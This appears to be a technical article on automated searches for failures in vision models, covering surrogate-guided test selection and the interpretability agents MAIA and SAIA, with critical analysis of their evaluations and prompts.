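More recent programs give the language model a narrower question. *HiBug2* (2025) asks it for combinations of attributes that would make one class look like another. The prompt refers to image classifiers in general, so this step does not use the target model's results. For tasks such as object detection, where a vision model handles each object in a picture separately, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to list likely difficulties to search for and attributes for grouping the data.

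### Choosing the next test from earlier results

A program that uses earlier results to choose new tests has to divide those tests between topics that have already produced failures and topics it has barely tested. For example, the vision model might have failed 3 of 10 tests with bananas on countertops and 0 of 2 with bananas in snow.

A greedy rule always tests the topic with the highest failure rate so far. If the model has failed three of ten tests with bananas on countertops and neither of two tests in snow, the rule will choose countertops every time. The countertop rate can never fall to zero after three failures, and the snow rate cannot change without a new test. But two passes are weak evidence that the model fails less often in snow, because a model with a 30% failure rate there would still pass two tests in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

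An exploring rule gives extra credit to candidates unlike those already tested. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, score each candidate as follows:

score = α · p + (1 − α) · d

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and d is the distance to the most similar earlier test, rescaled so that the nearest candidate gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The weight α is the current test's number divided by the total number of tests planned, capped at 0.85. The search therefore explores at first and concentrates on likely failures later.

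In the banana example, p is the observed failure rate, and d is 0 for the countertop and 1 for the snow. On test 13 of 200, α is 0.065. The countertop scores 0.065 × 0.3 = 0.02 and the snow scores 0.935, so the program tests a banana in snow. If that test fails, the failure rate for snow becomes 1 in 3, and even the greedy rule would now choose snow. If instead the next ten snow tests all pass, snow will have passed 12 in a row. A topic with a 30% failure rate would do that only 1.4% of the time, so there is good reason to return to the countertops.

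Had p and d stayed the same throughout, the rule would have switched to the countertop at test 154, when α reaches 0.77.

Kanwal and colleagues apply the rule to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Each test is a simulated scene with one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, at some position and angle on a table. The robot has to pick up the object. Simulating a scene is slow, so the program uses a surrogate model, a faster model trained on past outcomes, to predict in which scenes the robot will fail. The steps are as follows.

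1. Until the program has seen at least one success and one failure, it generates random scenes and runs the one farthest from all earlier scenes.
2. It then trains the surrogate on the object, position and angle in each scene it has run. The surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (150 here).
3. The program generates new candidates, some close to earlier failures and some elsewhere.
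4. It scores the candidates with the formula above and runs the best one.
5. It adds the outcome to its records, retrains the surrogate and returns to step 3.

The table gives the share of scenes that failed, as the median of ten runs.

| Target model | Random scenes | Farthest scene each time | Surrogate and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
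| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing distant scenes without a surrogate barely improved on random choice, so almost all of the gain came from predicting failures. OpenVLA failed so often that the search could improve little on random choice. The last column measures how well the search works, not the robot's failure rate, since GR00T-N1.6 fails on only about 36% of random scenes. The experiments cover one simulated task, and no similar experiment has tested the method on image classifiers.

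### Searching over image descriptions

The same idea works when the candidates are written descriptions of images. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) searched for failures in a dog classifier that was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet. They listed five attributes: weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint. After they removed impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night, 1,032 remained.

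To test a combination, the program inserts its values into a fixed sentence and gives the result to Stable Diffusion to generate pictures. It keeps only pictures that, according to CLIP, match that sentence better than the sentence for any of the other 1,031 combinations. Once it has kept 50, it measures the classifier's accuracy on them. This takes about 12 minutes per combination on one graphics card, or about 200 hours for all of them.

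Le Coz and colleagues tried two ways of using the results to choose the next combination. One is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the combinations with the lowest accuracy, mixes their attribute values to produce new ones, and occasionally changes a value at random. The other is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate model to choose the next test when each test takes a lot of computation. It starts by testing ten random combinations. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts accuracy from the attribute values, tests the combination with the lowest predicted accuracy, refits the model and repeats, never testing the same combination twice.

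To compare the methods, the researchers first measured accuracy on all 1,032 combinations. It was 98% for a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach, for instance, but 66% for a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% after testing about 40% of the combinations, according to the paper's text, or about 300 combinations, according to a figure caption. Either way, it would save more than half of the 200 hours, and the genetic algorithm came second.

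Both beat combinatorial testing, which runs once on a small set of combinations chosen so that every pair or triple of values appears at least once. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) used combinatorial testing to select its tests. Le Coz and colleagues found this method little better than picking combinations at random.

### Where a fixed program goes wrong

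A program with an attribute list cannot report a cause that is missing from the list. If the dog classifier failed on dogs wearing sunglasses, none of the 1,032 descriptions would mention them. The program might still encounter the failure, because Stable Diffusion sometimes added sunglasses to dogs on the beach, but it would report the beach as the cause. A person who looked at the pictures could notice the sunglasses and test the classifier on dogs wearing sunglasses in a garden.

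The values on a list can also be too coarse. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), which tests detectors on synthetic street scenes, found errors that disappeared after a small change in an object's pose or size. If a list has only "front", "side" and "rear" for pose, averaging the results for each value could hide such an error.

A search guided by a surrogate extrapolates from earlier results, so it may miss a combination that is difficult for a completely different reason from the others, as Le Coz and colleagues point out. Their linear model adds up the separate effects of the attributes, so it cannot represent two values that are harmless alone but cause failures together. It worked well on the dog classifier but may not work as well on another model.

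Fixed programs also tend to repeat near-identical failures, so the failure count can rise while the tester learns about fewer kinds of failure. Once the surrogate has learned that one region produces failures, the program can most easily find more by staying there. A variant of FATE-VLA that used a single decision tree as the surrogate raised EO-1's failure rate from 36.7% to 56.6%, but the failures covered less of the table than those from random testing (67.2% of positions against 70.8%). Another variant used a forest but simply ran the most distant scene that the forest predicted would fail. On GR00T-N1.6, its failures involved 84.8% of the objects, against 95.7% for random testing and 97.1% for the weighted score.

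Removing duplicates only partly solves the problem. *VLTest* (2026), which tests models that answer in words, discards repeated inputs by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the data). But two photographs of the same countertop from slightly different angles have different hashes, so both would be kept. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a feedback loop for the same kind of model, instead gives every failure one of 19 fixed labels. This groups similar failures, but a new kind of failure may be labeled "other".

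The third problem is that a search for failures also finds faults in the generated pictures. When Le Coz and colleagues asked for a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, almost all the pictures were cartoons. When they changed the rain to snow, the cartoons disappeared. A program that compared the two sets would report that rain causes the classifier's errors, when the cause might be the cartoon style.

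The risk is greater when the program adjusts the generator itself. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses feedback from a detector of AI-made images to train a generator to produce images that the detector mistakes for real ones. According to the paper, feedback from the detector alone can lead to implausible images, so it adds a constraint on their appearance. Anyone running one of these programs should look through the images behind its worst-scoring topics before acting on the results.

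## Running the loop with an agent: MAIA

Unlike a program with a fixed list of attributes, an agent can follow up on details that appear in its images by accident, such as sunglasses in pictures of dogs. It can do this because a vision-language model looks at each batch of results before writing the next experiment.

MIT CSAIL designed MAIA to answer questions about any part of a vision model, but evaluated it mostly on neurons. A neuron, or unit, is a small component of a network that produces a number, called its activation, for each image. Researchers usually want to know which kinds of image make that number high. On a much smaller scale, MIT CSAIL also used the same loop to look for failures, by examining the classifier's score for one label, such as "labrador", instead of a neuron's activation.

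### What the agent can do

MAIA's backbone is GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The system prompt contains the documentation for a small Python library, and the user prompt contains the task. In each round, GPT-4V writes a list of hypotheses and one Python function that tests them, then receives the resulting numbers and images.

The library has two classes. The first, `System`, holds the target model, or one unit of it identified by layer and number. Given a list of images, it returns the activation for each image and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the regions that caused the activation. The second, `Tools`, contains the following functions.

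| Function | What it does | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Finds the 15 images with the highest activations | ImageNet's validation pictures |
| `text2image` | Generates an image from each written prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| `edit_images` | Generates an image, then edits a copy of it according to an instruction | InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | Describes the highlighted region of each image | A new instance of GPT-4V |
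| `summarize_images` | Describes what a group of images has in common | A new instance of GPT-4V |
| `log_experiment` | Saves results for later rounds | The agent's own log |

The editing function starts from a written prompt, so it edits generated pictures, whereas LANCE edits real photographs. The backbone selects which results to log, and any it leaves out are unavailable in later rounds.

### One run, step by step

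The MIT CSAIL news article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a MAIA run on a neuron that turned out to respond to ties.

1. The agent retrieves the dataset exemplars. They show people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks.
2. It lists hypotheses that fit these pictures: the neuron may respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties.
3. It generates and edits images to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment it adds a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rises.
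4. It revises the list. If the edit left the face alone, neither the chin nor the expression can explain the rise, so the tie is the best remaining explanation.
5. When it is confident in an explanation, it writes a description and a short label.

A single edit cannot establish what the neuron responds to, which might be chins as well as ties, or only ties worn by people. In another of the paper's examples, which bears on the second possibility, the agent varies the wearer by generating a bow tie on a pet and another on a child.

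The user prompt instructs the backbone to keep going until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses. The description should be specific ("dogs running on the grass", not just "dog") and complete. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the description should list them all, joined by "OR".

### Checking the descriptions on new images

Researchers at MIT CSAIL ran MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the part of CLIP that processes images. They compared MAIA's labels with those from MILAN and human experts.

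MILAN, an earlier system from the same group, labels a neuron in one pass by describing its dataset exemplars, without running experiments. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that it chooses the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the highlighted regions. This favours descriptions that fit those regions much better than they fit regions in general, so "striped fur" can score higher than "an object".

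The experts labelled a quarter of the neurons, using the same prompt and tools as the agent and writing their own Python experiments. According to the first version of the paper, which MIT CSAIL released in April 2024, there were eight experts, all interpretability researchers. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the difficult ones.

No one knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the researchers tested how well each label predicted the neuron's activation on new images.

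1. GPT-4 reads each label and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated images. Three labels for a neuron give 42 prompts.
2. Another instance of GPT-4 takes one label at a time and picks, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the researchers measure the neuron's average activation on each set of seven.

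If a label is good, the neuron activates strongly on the first set and weakly on the second. Pooling the prompts also penalises incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one method labels it a train neuron. Prompts about dogs, written from another method's label, may then end up in the train label's "unrelated" set, where they produce high activations.

MAIA's labels predicted high activations better than MILAN's on all three models, and often about as well as the experts' labels. The first version of the paper breaks the results down by layer. These are the average activations for ResNet-152 on the images that should activate the neuron.

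| Part of ResNet-152 | Units | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 7.23 | 7.28 | 7.83 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 5.41 | 7.10 | 7.89 |

Nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes from the last block. The largest gain in CLIP is also in the last block (from 3.56 to 4.90), and the largest in DINO is in the ninth layer (from 3.50 to 6.31). Units in later layers tend to respond to things that people can name, which may be why experiments described in words help most there. The experts did twice as well as MAIA in block 3, but they labelled only about six of its 25 units, so that gap could be due to chance.

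This evaluation ranks the three methods against one another. MIT CSAIL acknowledges that it is informative only if the labels lead to relevant prompts. If all three methods miss that a neuron also responds to umbrellas, no prompt will mention umbrellas, and the omission will not lower any label's score.

Atkinson and Feucht also object, drawing on earlier work on language models, that predicting when a unit activates does not show what the unit does in the network. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the model's output changes. Correctly labelling a unit "snow" therefore does not show that the classifier relies on snow to recognise huskies.

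### Neurons with known answers

To compare descriptions with a correct answer, MIT CSAIL built 85 synthetic neurons. Each is a program that combines Grounded DINO, which finds objects named in a text, with SAM, which outlines them. A synthetic neuron for "stripes" highlights any stripes in a picture, and its activation is the detector's confidence that they are there.

Some of these neurons respond to a single concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. A third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash, so the agent has to work out that a picture of a dog without a leash will score low.

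Human judges saw the correct answer and two descriptions, and picked the description that better matched the answer. For a neuron whose answer was "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | Share of trials won by the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |

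The first result is solid, but the second is best read as a tie. MIT CSAIL describes MAIA's labels as slightly preferred to the experts', with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, which looks far too small. The experts labelled a quarter of the neurons, about 21, and each comparison had ten judges, according to the first version of the paper. With about 210 trials, the usual formula gives a margin of about 7 points.

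A description can also win a comparison without being correct. A judge can prefer MAIA's description of a leash-dependent neuron because it mentions dogs, even if it never mentions the leash. The synthetic neurons cover only concepts that the detector can find. MIT CSAIL points out that real neurons may detect edges, or the spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels, and the synthetic neurons cannot imitate these.

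### Which tools matter

The researchers repeated the neuron test with some tools removed. MAIA did best when it started from dataset exemplars, which are real images, and then ran further tests on generated images. It did worse when it could use only one of the two. This makes sense because exemplars suggest what to test, and generated images can separate features that appear together in photographs.

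Replacing Stable Diffusion with the newer DALL-E 3 improved the average results. MIT CSAIL concludes that the agent is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. But the evaluation also generates its test images with DALL-E 3, so part of the gain may come from using the same generator in both places. In the first version of the paper, average activations on the matching images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but fell slightly for DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88.

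MAIA did significantly worse when MIT CSAIL replaced its backbone, GPT-4V, with freely available vision-language models, though early experiments suggested that fine-tuning might help.

### Looking for failures in a classifier

To look for failures in ResNet-152, the researchers connected the classifier's score for one ImageNet label to the `System` class. They asked the agent to find settings in which pictures of the object score relatively low, or varieties of the object that score clearly higher than others. The prompt lists gender, ethnicity, context and breed among the types of bias to consider.

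For "labrador retriever", the agent found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which suggests it favours yellow ones. For "flagpole", the agent found no difference between the pictures it tried.

MIT CSAIL calls this experiment exploratory and says it finds only broad categories of failure, and the project's website calls it a preliminary demonstration. The results are examples from selected labels, without failure rates, so they are hypotheses to test and not confirmed systematic failures. The classifier may still label black labradors correctly despite their lower score, and the difference might come from how Stable Diffusion draws black dogs. A tester could check by running the classifier on real photographs of black and yellow labradors.

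The flagpole result also calls for caution, because the agent tries only the settings it proposes. MIT CSAIL warns that a problem may exist even when MAIA finds no evidence of it.

### Removing units that depend on the background

The strongest evidence that MAIA can help with failures comes from an experiment on a failure the researchers already knew about. They trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, on Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against one type of background, such as snow or a beach. The test pictures pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes.

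The last layer of the classifier has 512 units. The researchers first picked the 50 most informative with ℓ1 regularisation, a way of fitting a model that sets most of its weights to zero. MAIA then investigated each unit separately to decide whether it was selective, meaning that it responded to one breed in any setting, or spurious. In the runs described in the first version of the paper, MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different environments. If the exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the unit was responding to the background.

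MAIA judged 22 units to be selective. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on only those 22 units, still using the biased pictures, and compared it with several alternatives. In the table, "balanced data" means pictures in which breed and background are not linked.

| How the units were chosen | Units | Used balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
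| ℓ1 regularisation | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| MILAN | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| MILAN's method with GPT-4V | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points over the original model. Before MAIA ran, cutting the 512 units to 50 had gained 4.8 of those points, and MAIA's selection added the other 5.8.

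The two MILAN rows help to show where those 5.8 points came from. When GPT-4V judged the units from their exemplars alone, accuracy was 0.690, lower than the average for a random choice. With tools and several rounds of experiments, the same model reached 0.837. GPT-4V's general knowledge was therefore not enough, and the experiments made a large difference. The result also partly answers Atkinson and Feucht's objection by showing that the agent's judgements about units affect the classifier's accuracy.

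Three conditions made the task easier than most real searches. First, the agent was checking for a known type of failure. The prompt told it to look for units that depend on something other than the dog, and listed the five environments in the training pictures, though not which breed went with which. Second, Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the Spawrious pictures, and MAIA generates its test pictures with v1.5, so they probably look much like the ones the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on photographs might respond less predictably to generated pictures. Third, the prompt told the agent to choose "spurious" whenever it was unsure. This rule is sensible when discarding a good unit does little harm, but it would produce false alarms in a search for failures.

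### Edits that go wrong

If an image tool does not do what the agent asked, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a well-designed experiment. MIT CSAIL found that InstructPix2Pix sometimes fails to remove an object, removes the wrong one, or changes too much or too little of the picture. It has particular trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion sometimes adds objects, leaves them out, or gives an attribute to the wrong part of a scene. It is also unreliable with negative requests such as "a flagpole without a flag".

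The documentation therefore tells the backbone to avoid words like "remove". For example, it should replace a bow tie with a plain shirt instead of removing the bow tie. This reduces the errors but does not eliminate them.

Suppose the agent asks for a flagpole without a flag, the generator draws the flag anyway, and the classifier's score stays high. The agent might conclude that the classifier does not rely on flags, even though it has never seen the classifier's response to a bare pole. As with scripted loops, a tester should check the generated pictures.

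### Conclusions from too few images

MIT CSAIL lists confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples as common pitfalls that require human steering. The first version of the MAIA paper describes a run with both. The agent generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any dataset exemplar. It then stopped and gave the neuron an overly specific label based on that picture, without testing whether a more general description would fit.

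The design of the tools makes small samples likely. The image generator returns one picture per prompt, and the examples in the documentation use one to three prompts at a time. One picture of a black labrador differs from one picture of a yellow labrador in pose, lighting and background as well as colour. The backbone can request more pictures by repeating the prompt, but the neuron prompt doesn't specify how many are needed.

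### What the blind describer can and cannot fix

The main safeguard against confirmation bias is that a new instance of GPT-4V describes the images when the agent calls `describe_images` or `summarize_images`. This instance has no access to the earlier experiments or the current hypotheses. If the agent is testing whether a neuron responds to neckties, it may report a necktie in every highlighted region, where the new instance, without that hypothesis, may report a collar.

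This protects only the agent's interpretation of its images, not its choice of which images to make or its decision to stop. In the underwater case, a blind describer could have correctly reported an underwater scene, but the conclusion would still have been wrong because the agent never tested the same subject on land.

The describer is also optional. MIT CSAIL observed that the agent called it when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the pictures were complex. But confirmation bias does the most harm when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and the agent may not call the describer then. A tester could make the program call it after every experiment.

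Even then, the describer is another copy of the backbone, so it is likely to miss the same things. `describe_images` also takes a title for each picture, which according to the documentation labels the output. In the documentation's examples, the titles are the prompts that generated the pictures. Anyone adapting the code should make sure the describer never sees them, because the test is no longer blind if the describer can read a title such as "a man in a necktie".

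### An instruction that discounts contrary evidence

The neuron prompt includes an instruction to the backbone that may make confirmation bias worse: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments."

Suppose the exemplars reach an activation of 8 and the agent's hypothesis is "neckties". The agent generates an image of a necktie hanging in a wardrobe, and the activation is 1. This is strong evidence that a necktie alone is not enough, but because 1 is lower than 8, the hypothesis stays the same under the rule. Next, the agent generates an image of a boy in a red bow tie, and the activation is 9. The rule now allows the agent to update its hypothesis, which may become "boys in red bow ties".

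If the agent follows the rule literally, a failed prediction can never lead it to revise its description, while each new record can shift the description towards whatever happened to be in that one picture. This matches the underwater run and resembles the FIND run in which the agent's conclusion did not fit the low score for "train".

The rule to ignore low activations is plausibly meant to protect a good hypothesis from bad pictures. The task is to find what activates the neuron most strongly, and an activation is sometimes low only because the generator drew a poor necktie. But the agent can guard against this better by asking the describer whether the picture contains a necktie. If it does, the low activation should count against the hypothesis.

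By contrast, other parts of the prompt instruct the backbone to draw conclusions from the data and to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. The log can also include an instruction to keep experimenting when activations fall below a threshold set from the exemplars. This instruction keeps the agent from stopping after a low result, but it does not direct the agent to reconsider the hypothesis, and it no longer applies once a single picture exceeds the threshold. The tool experiments did not vary the prompt, so they do not measure how much this instruction matters in practice.

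The rule is harder to defend in a search for failures. The first version of MIT CSAIL's paper includes the prompt for the ResNet-152 experiment, which asks for situations where the score is low even though the object is present. That prompt contains the same line about higher activations. Under a literal reading, the agent should not update its hypotheses when it finds the low-scoring cases it was asked to find.

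The Spawrious prompt also contains the line, but partly offsets it by requiring the agent to run more experiments if it finds any sign that a unit is spurious, such as a response to a second breed. A tester who reuses MAIA's prompts could replace the line with an instruction to write down what each hypothesis predicts before running an experiment, and to revise any hypothesis whose prediction fails.

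### Later versions and other backbones

In July 2026, the MIT CSAIL project website still presented the 2024 system, and the group's publication list showed no successor. The public code covers labelling real and synthetic neurons and requires an OpenAI account. Anyone using it to search for classifier failures may have to connect the classifier's scores and adapt the prompt themselves.

Other projects have reused MAIA's design with different backbone models. One of them, SAIA, builds on MAIA's library. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* explains that MAIA's original code used a preview version of GPT-4V, while SAIA can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MAIA had to put each experiment in a single function and rely on each tool to display its results in a set format. SAIA can use several blocks of code per experiment, reuse earlier variables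 and arrange images and text in any layout, which makes it easier to compare new results with old ones.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts inside image models, with a shortened prompt for vision-language models that run on local hardware. The program prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. The system prompt instructs the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results, whether or not activations rise. But it also recommends experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time, so the agent needs to repeat them before it can rely on a difference between two pictures.

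MAIA's published scores come from an agent running on a 2023 backbone with older image tools. A current model may design better experiments, and a current image editor may follow instructions more faithfully. But neither change would fix a prompt that leads the agent to discount low scores, or make the agent collect enough images before it stops.

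## Making the agent check its own conclusion: SAIA

MAIA's backbone decides when to stop testing a hypothesis, and in the underwater run it stopped too early. SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, adds a test of the conclusion once the backbone decides to stop.

SAIA has a narrower task than MAIA. It looks for attribute reliance, where a model depends on a visual feature other than the object itself, such as flowers for a vase detector. It needs only one score per image from the model, so it can test a classifier, an object detector or CLIP.

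### One round, step by step

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes the following procedure.

1. The user names a target model and an object, such as a teddy bear. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, investigates as MAIA does until it reaches a conclusion.
2. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 prompts, all for images that contain the object. Ten include the attribute and should score high. The other ten leave it out and should score low. Everything else varies within each set.
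3. The image generator FLUX.1-dev makes the images, and the target model scores them.
4. The program compares the average scores of the two sets. If the gap is large enough, the agent stops and returns its conclusion.
5. Otherwise the agent receives the 20 images with their prompts and scores, along with ten dataset exemplars. It looks for whatever explains the exceptions, lists new hypotheses and returns to step 1.

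Most runs end after two to four rounds. The program allows at most ten, which cost about $3. If no conclusion has passed after ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that fit the scores best, although the best of ten noisy results can look good by chance.

The researchers chose the required gap by trial and error. Anyone testing a different model has to choose a new gap, because that model's scores may span a different range. On generated pictures of teachers, for instance, CLIP's average score was 0.22 with the attribute and 0.17 without it, so a gap that suits a detector with scores from 0 to 1 would rule out nearly every conclusion about CLIP.

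### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

In one run on a teddy bear detector, the agent first concluded that the detector relied on educational settings. The workshop poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows some of the images used to test this. Three that should have scored high scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three that should have scored low scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. The first group has the higher average, as expected, but its 0.41 is below every score in the second group.

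The agent then looked for what the highest-scoring images had in common and found that they showed a child interacting with the bear. Educational scenes without people scored only moderately, and moving a solitary bear to different surroundings made little difference. The agent therefore replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" for the next round. The first conclusion had predicted scores to some extent because classrooms often contain children.

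The poster also shows a run on a suit detector, where the agent first concluded that the detector relies on corporate settings. Some corporate images then scored low and some others scored high, so the agent started again and tested the camera angle and the wearer's gender. It then concluded that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. This time the images expected to score high scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those expected to score low scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, so the agent stopped.

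In both runs, the first conclusion named a setting where the real cause is common. More photographs of men in offices could never have exposed the mistake. Exposing it required images of suits outside offices and of offices where the suit scored low.

### Changes to MAIA's instructions

SAIA's prompts also fix part of the problem with MAIA's rule about updating only on higher activations. The corresponding line instructs the backbone to update its hypotheses based on the images and their scores, without requiring higher scores than before. A failed prediction can therefore change the hypothesis within a round as well as between rounds.

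The reflection prompt also presents the conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make the backbone more likely to reject it. It then instructs the backbone to group all high-scoring images together, whichever set they came from, and to note similar prompts that produced different scores. These steps draw the agent's attention to exceptions, which MAIA's backbone had to look for itself.

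SAIA's experiments can still rely on small samples. The documentation now includes an example that generates five images from the same prompt and averages their scores, but most of the other examples still use one image per prompt. SAIA's image describer, like MAIA's, is not reliably blind to the prompts that generated the images, because it can still receive them as titles.

### A benchmark of planted reliances

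To measure how often the agent is right, the researchers built 130 target models with known answers. Each combines two detectors. Grounding DINO detects the object, and a second detector lowers the score if a planted attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, is missing. The second detector is SigLIP, which matches pictures to phrases, except when the attribute is age or gender, which FairFace estimates from faces.

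The following breakdown comes from the appendix, which lists the models by object and attribute. The lists add up to 131 models, one more than the paper's total.

| Planted attribute | Kinds | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 5 | A red bus | 25 |
| Material of the object | 2 | A wooden bench | 6 |
| Setting | 6 | A bird on a beach | 33 |
| State of the object | 1 | A keyboard with someone typing on it | 7 |
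| Age or gender, common association | 4 | A tie on a man | 30 |
| Age or gender, reversed association | The same 4 | A tie on a woman | 30 |

The strength of the reliance depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, the model multiplies the score by α when the attribute is missing, and a higher α means a stronger reliance. These claims conflict, because multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score. An appendix has the same conflict, calling α = 1 "no discount" but reporting that accuracy collapses once α exceeds 0.5.

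The poster gives a rule that resolves the conflict. If O(x) is the object detector's score for image x, the model's score C(x) is

- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if x does not contain the object;
- O(x), if x contains the object and the attribute;
- (1 − α) · O(x), if x contains the object without the attribute.

Suppose the object detector gives a bird in a forest a score of 0.9, and the planted attribute is a beach. The model's score is then 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.09 at α = 0.9. The larger α lowers the score more, which matches the experiments, where 0.9 is the strong setting and 0.5 is the weak one. It is also consistent with the appendix, if "no discount" was meant for α = 0.

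At α = 0.9, an image that lacks either the attribute or the object can score at most 0.1. If the generator draws an empty forest instead of a bird in a forest, the agent gets a similarly low score and has to look at the picture to find out why.

These models are simpler than a trained network because each has one planted cause, which a short phrase can describe and an existing detector can recognise. Every model has a reliance to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often SAIA reports one that isn't there. The prompt's instruction to reveal the classifier's biases also implies that some exist. A conclusion about an unbiased model should fail the check in step 4, but after ten rounds SAIA would still return the one that fit best. Users therefore need to know whether the conclusion they receive passed the check.

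### Predictiveness over the rounds

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* mainly evaluates conclusions by their predictiveness score. For each conclusion, the researchers generate ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. They then sort the images into high and low by applying a cut-off to the target model's actual scores. The predictiveness score is the share of images for which the prediction matches the result. Guessing would give about 50%.

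The cut-off can change the result a lot. For the six teddy bear images above, a cut-off of 0.6 puts five of the six on the predicted side, a predictiveness of 83%. A cut-off of 0.45 puts only three there, which is no better than guessing.

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds at both strengths and approached the score of the correct descriptions, which the researchers used as an upper limit. It started lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.9, fluctuated more in the early rounds and took longer to level off, as one would expect when a missing attribute only halves the score.

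The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a MILAN-style method, which describes the highest-scoring exemplars without running experiments;
- a MAIA-style agent, which runs experiments but does not test its conclusion afterwards;
- ten independent MAIA-style agents, from which the researchers kept the conclusion with the highest predictiveness.

SAIA scored higher than all three alternatives at both strengths. The MAIA-style agents used the same backbone and tools as SAIA, so their lower scores are not due to the older models used in the original MAIA.

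### Whether better predictions mean better explanations

SAIA has an advantage on this measure partly because its agent checks its conclusion with a similar test, so it can adapt in a way that methods without such a test can't. The agent keeps working until its conclusion separates ten images that should score high from ten that should score low, and the researchers then grade the conclusion on ten more of each. One test compares averages and the other counts individual images, but a conclusion that does well on the agent's test will usually do well on the researchers' test.

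The ten-agent comparison rules out part of this explanation. The researchers picked the most predictive of the ten agents' conclusions, so it also benefited from selection, and SAIA still beat it. SAIA's gain must therefore come from more than keeping the luckiest of several attempts. But the ten agents never saw test results, whereas SAIA sees the images and can change its conclusion to fit them. Each round uses new images, so SAIA can't memorise the answers. It can still learn which descriptions work with this prompt writer and image generator.

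A description can predict scores well and still be wrong about the cause. SAIA concluded that one bench detector favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", when it actually responded to wooden benches or to beach settings. The researchers suspect the error arose because such benches are often wooden. An image generator asked for traditional park benches would mostly draw wooden ones, which score high, while requests for other benches would produce many made of metal or concrete, which score low. The wrong description could therefore pass the test, and only an image of a metal bench with a backrest in a park would expose the error.

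In a comparison that involved no new images, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the planted reliance and two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which was closer in meaning to the reliance. GPT-4 judged each pair ten times. At α = 0.9, it preferred SAIA's description 59%, 60% or 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. The preference was weaker at α = 0.5.

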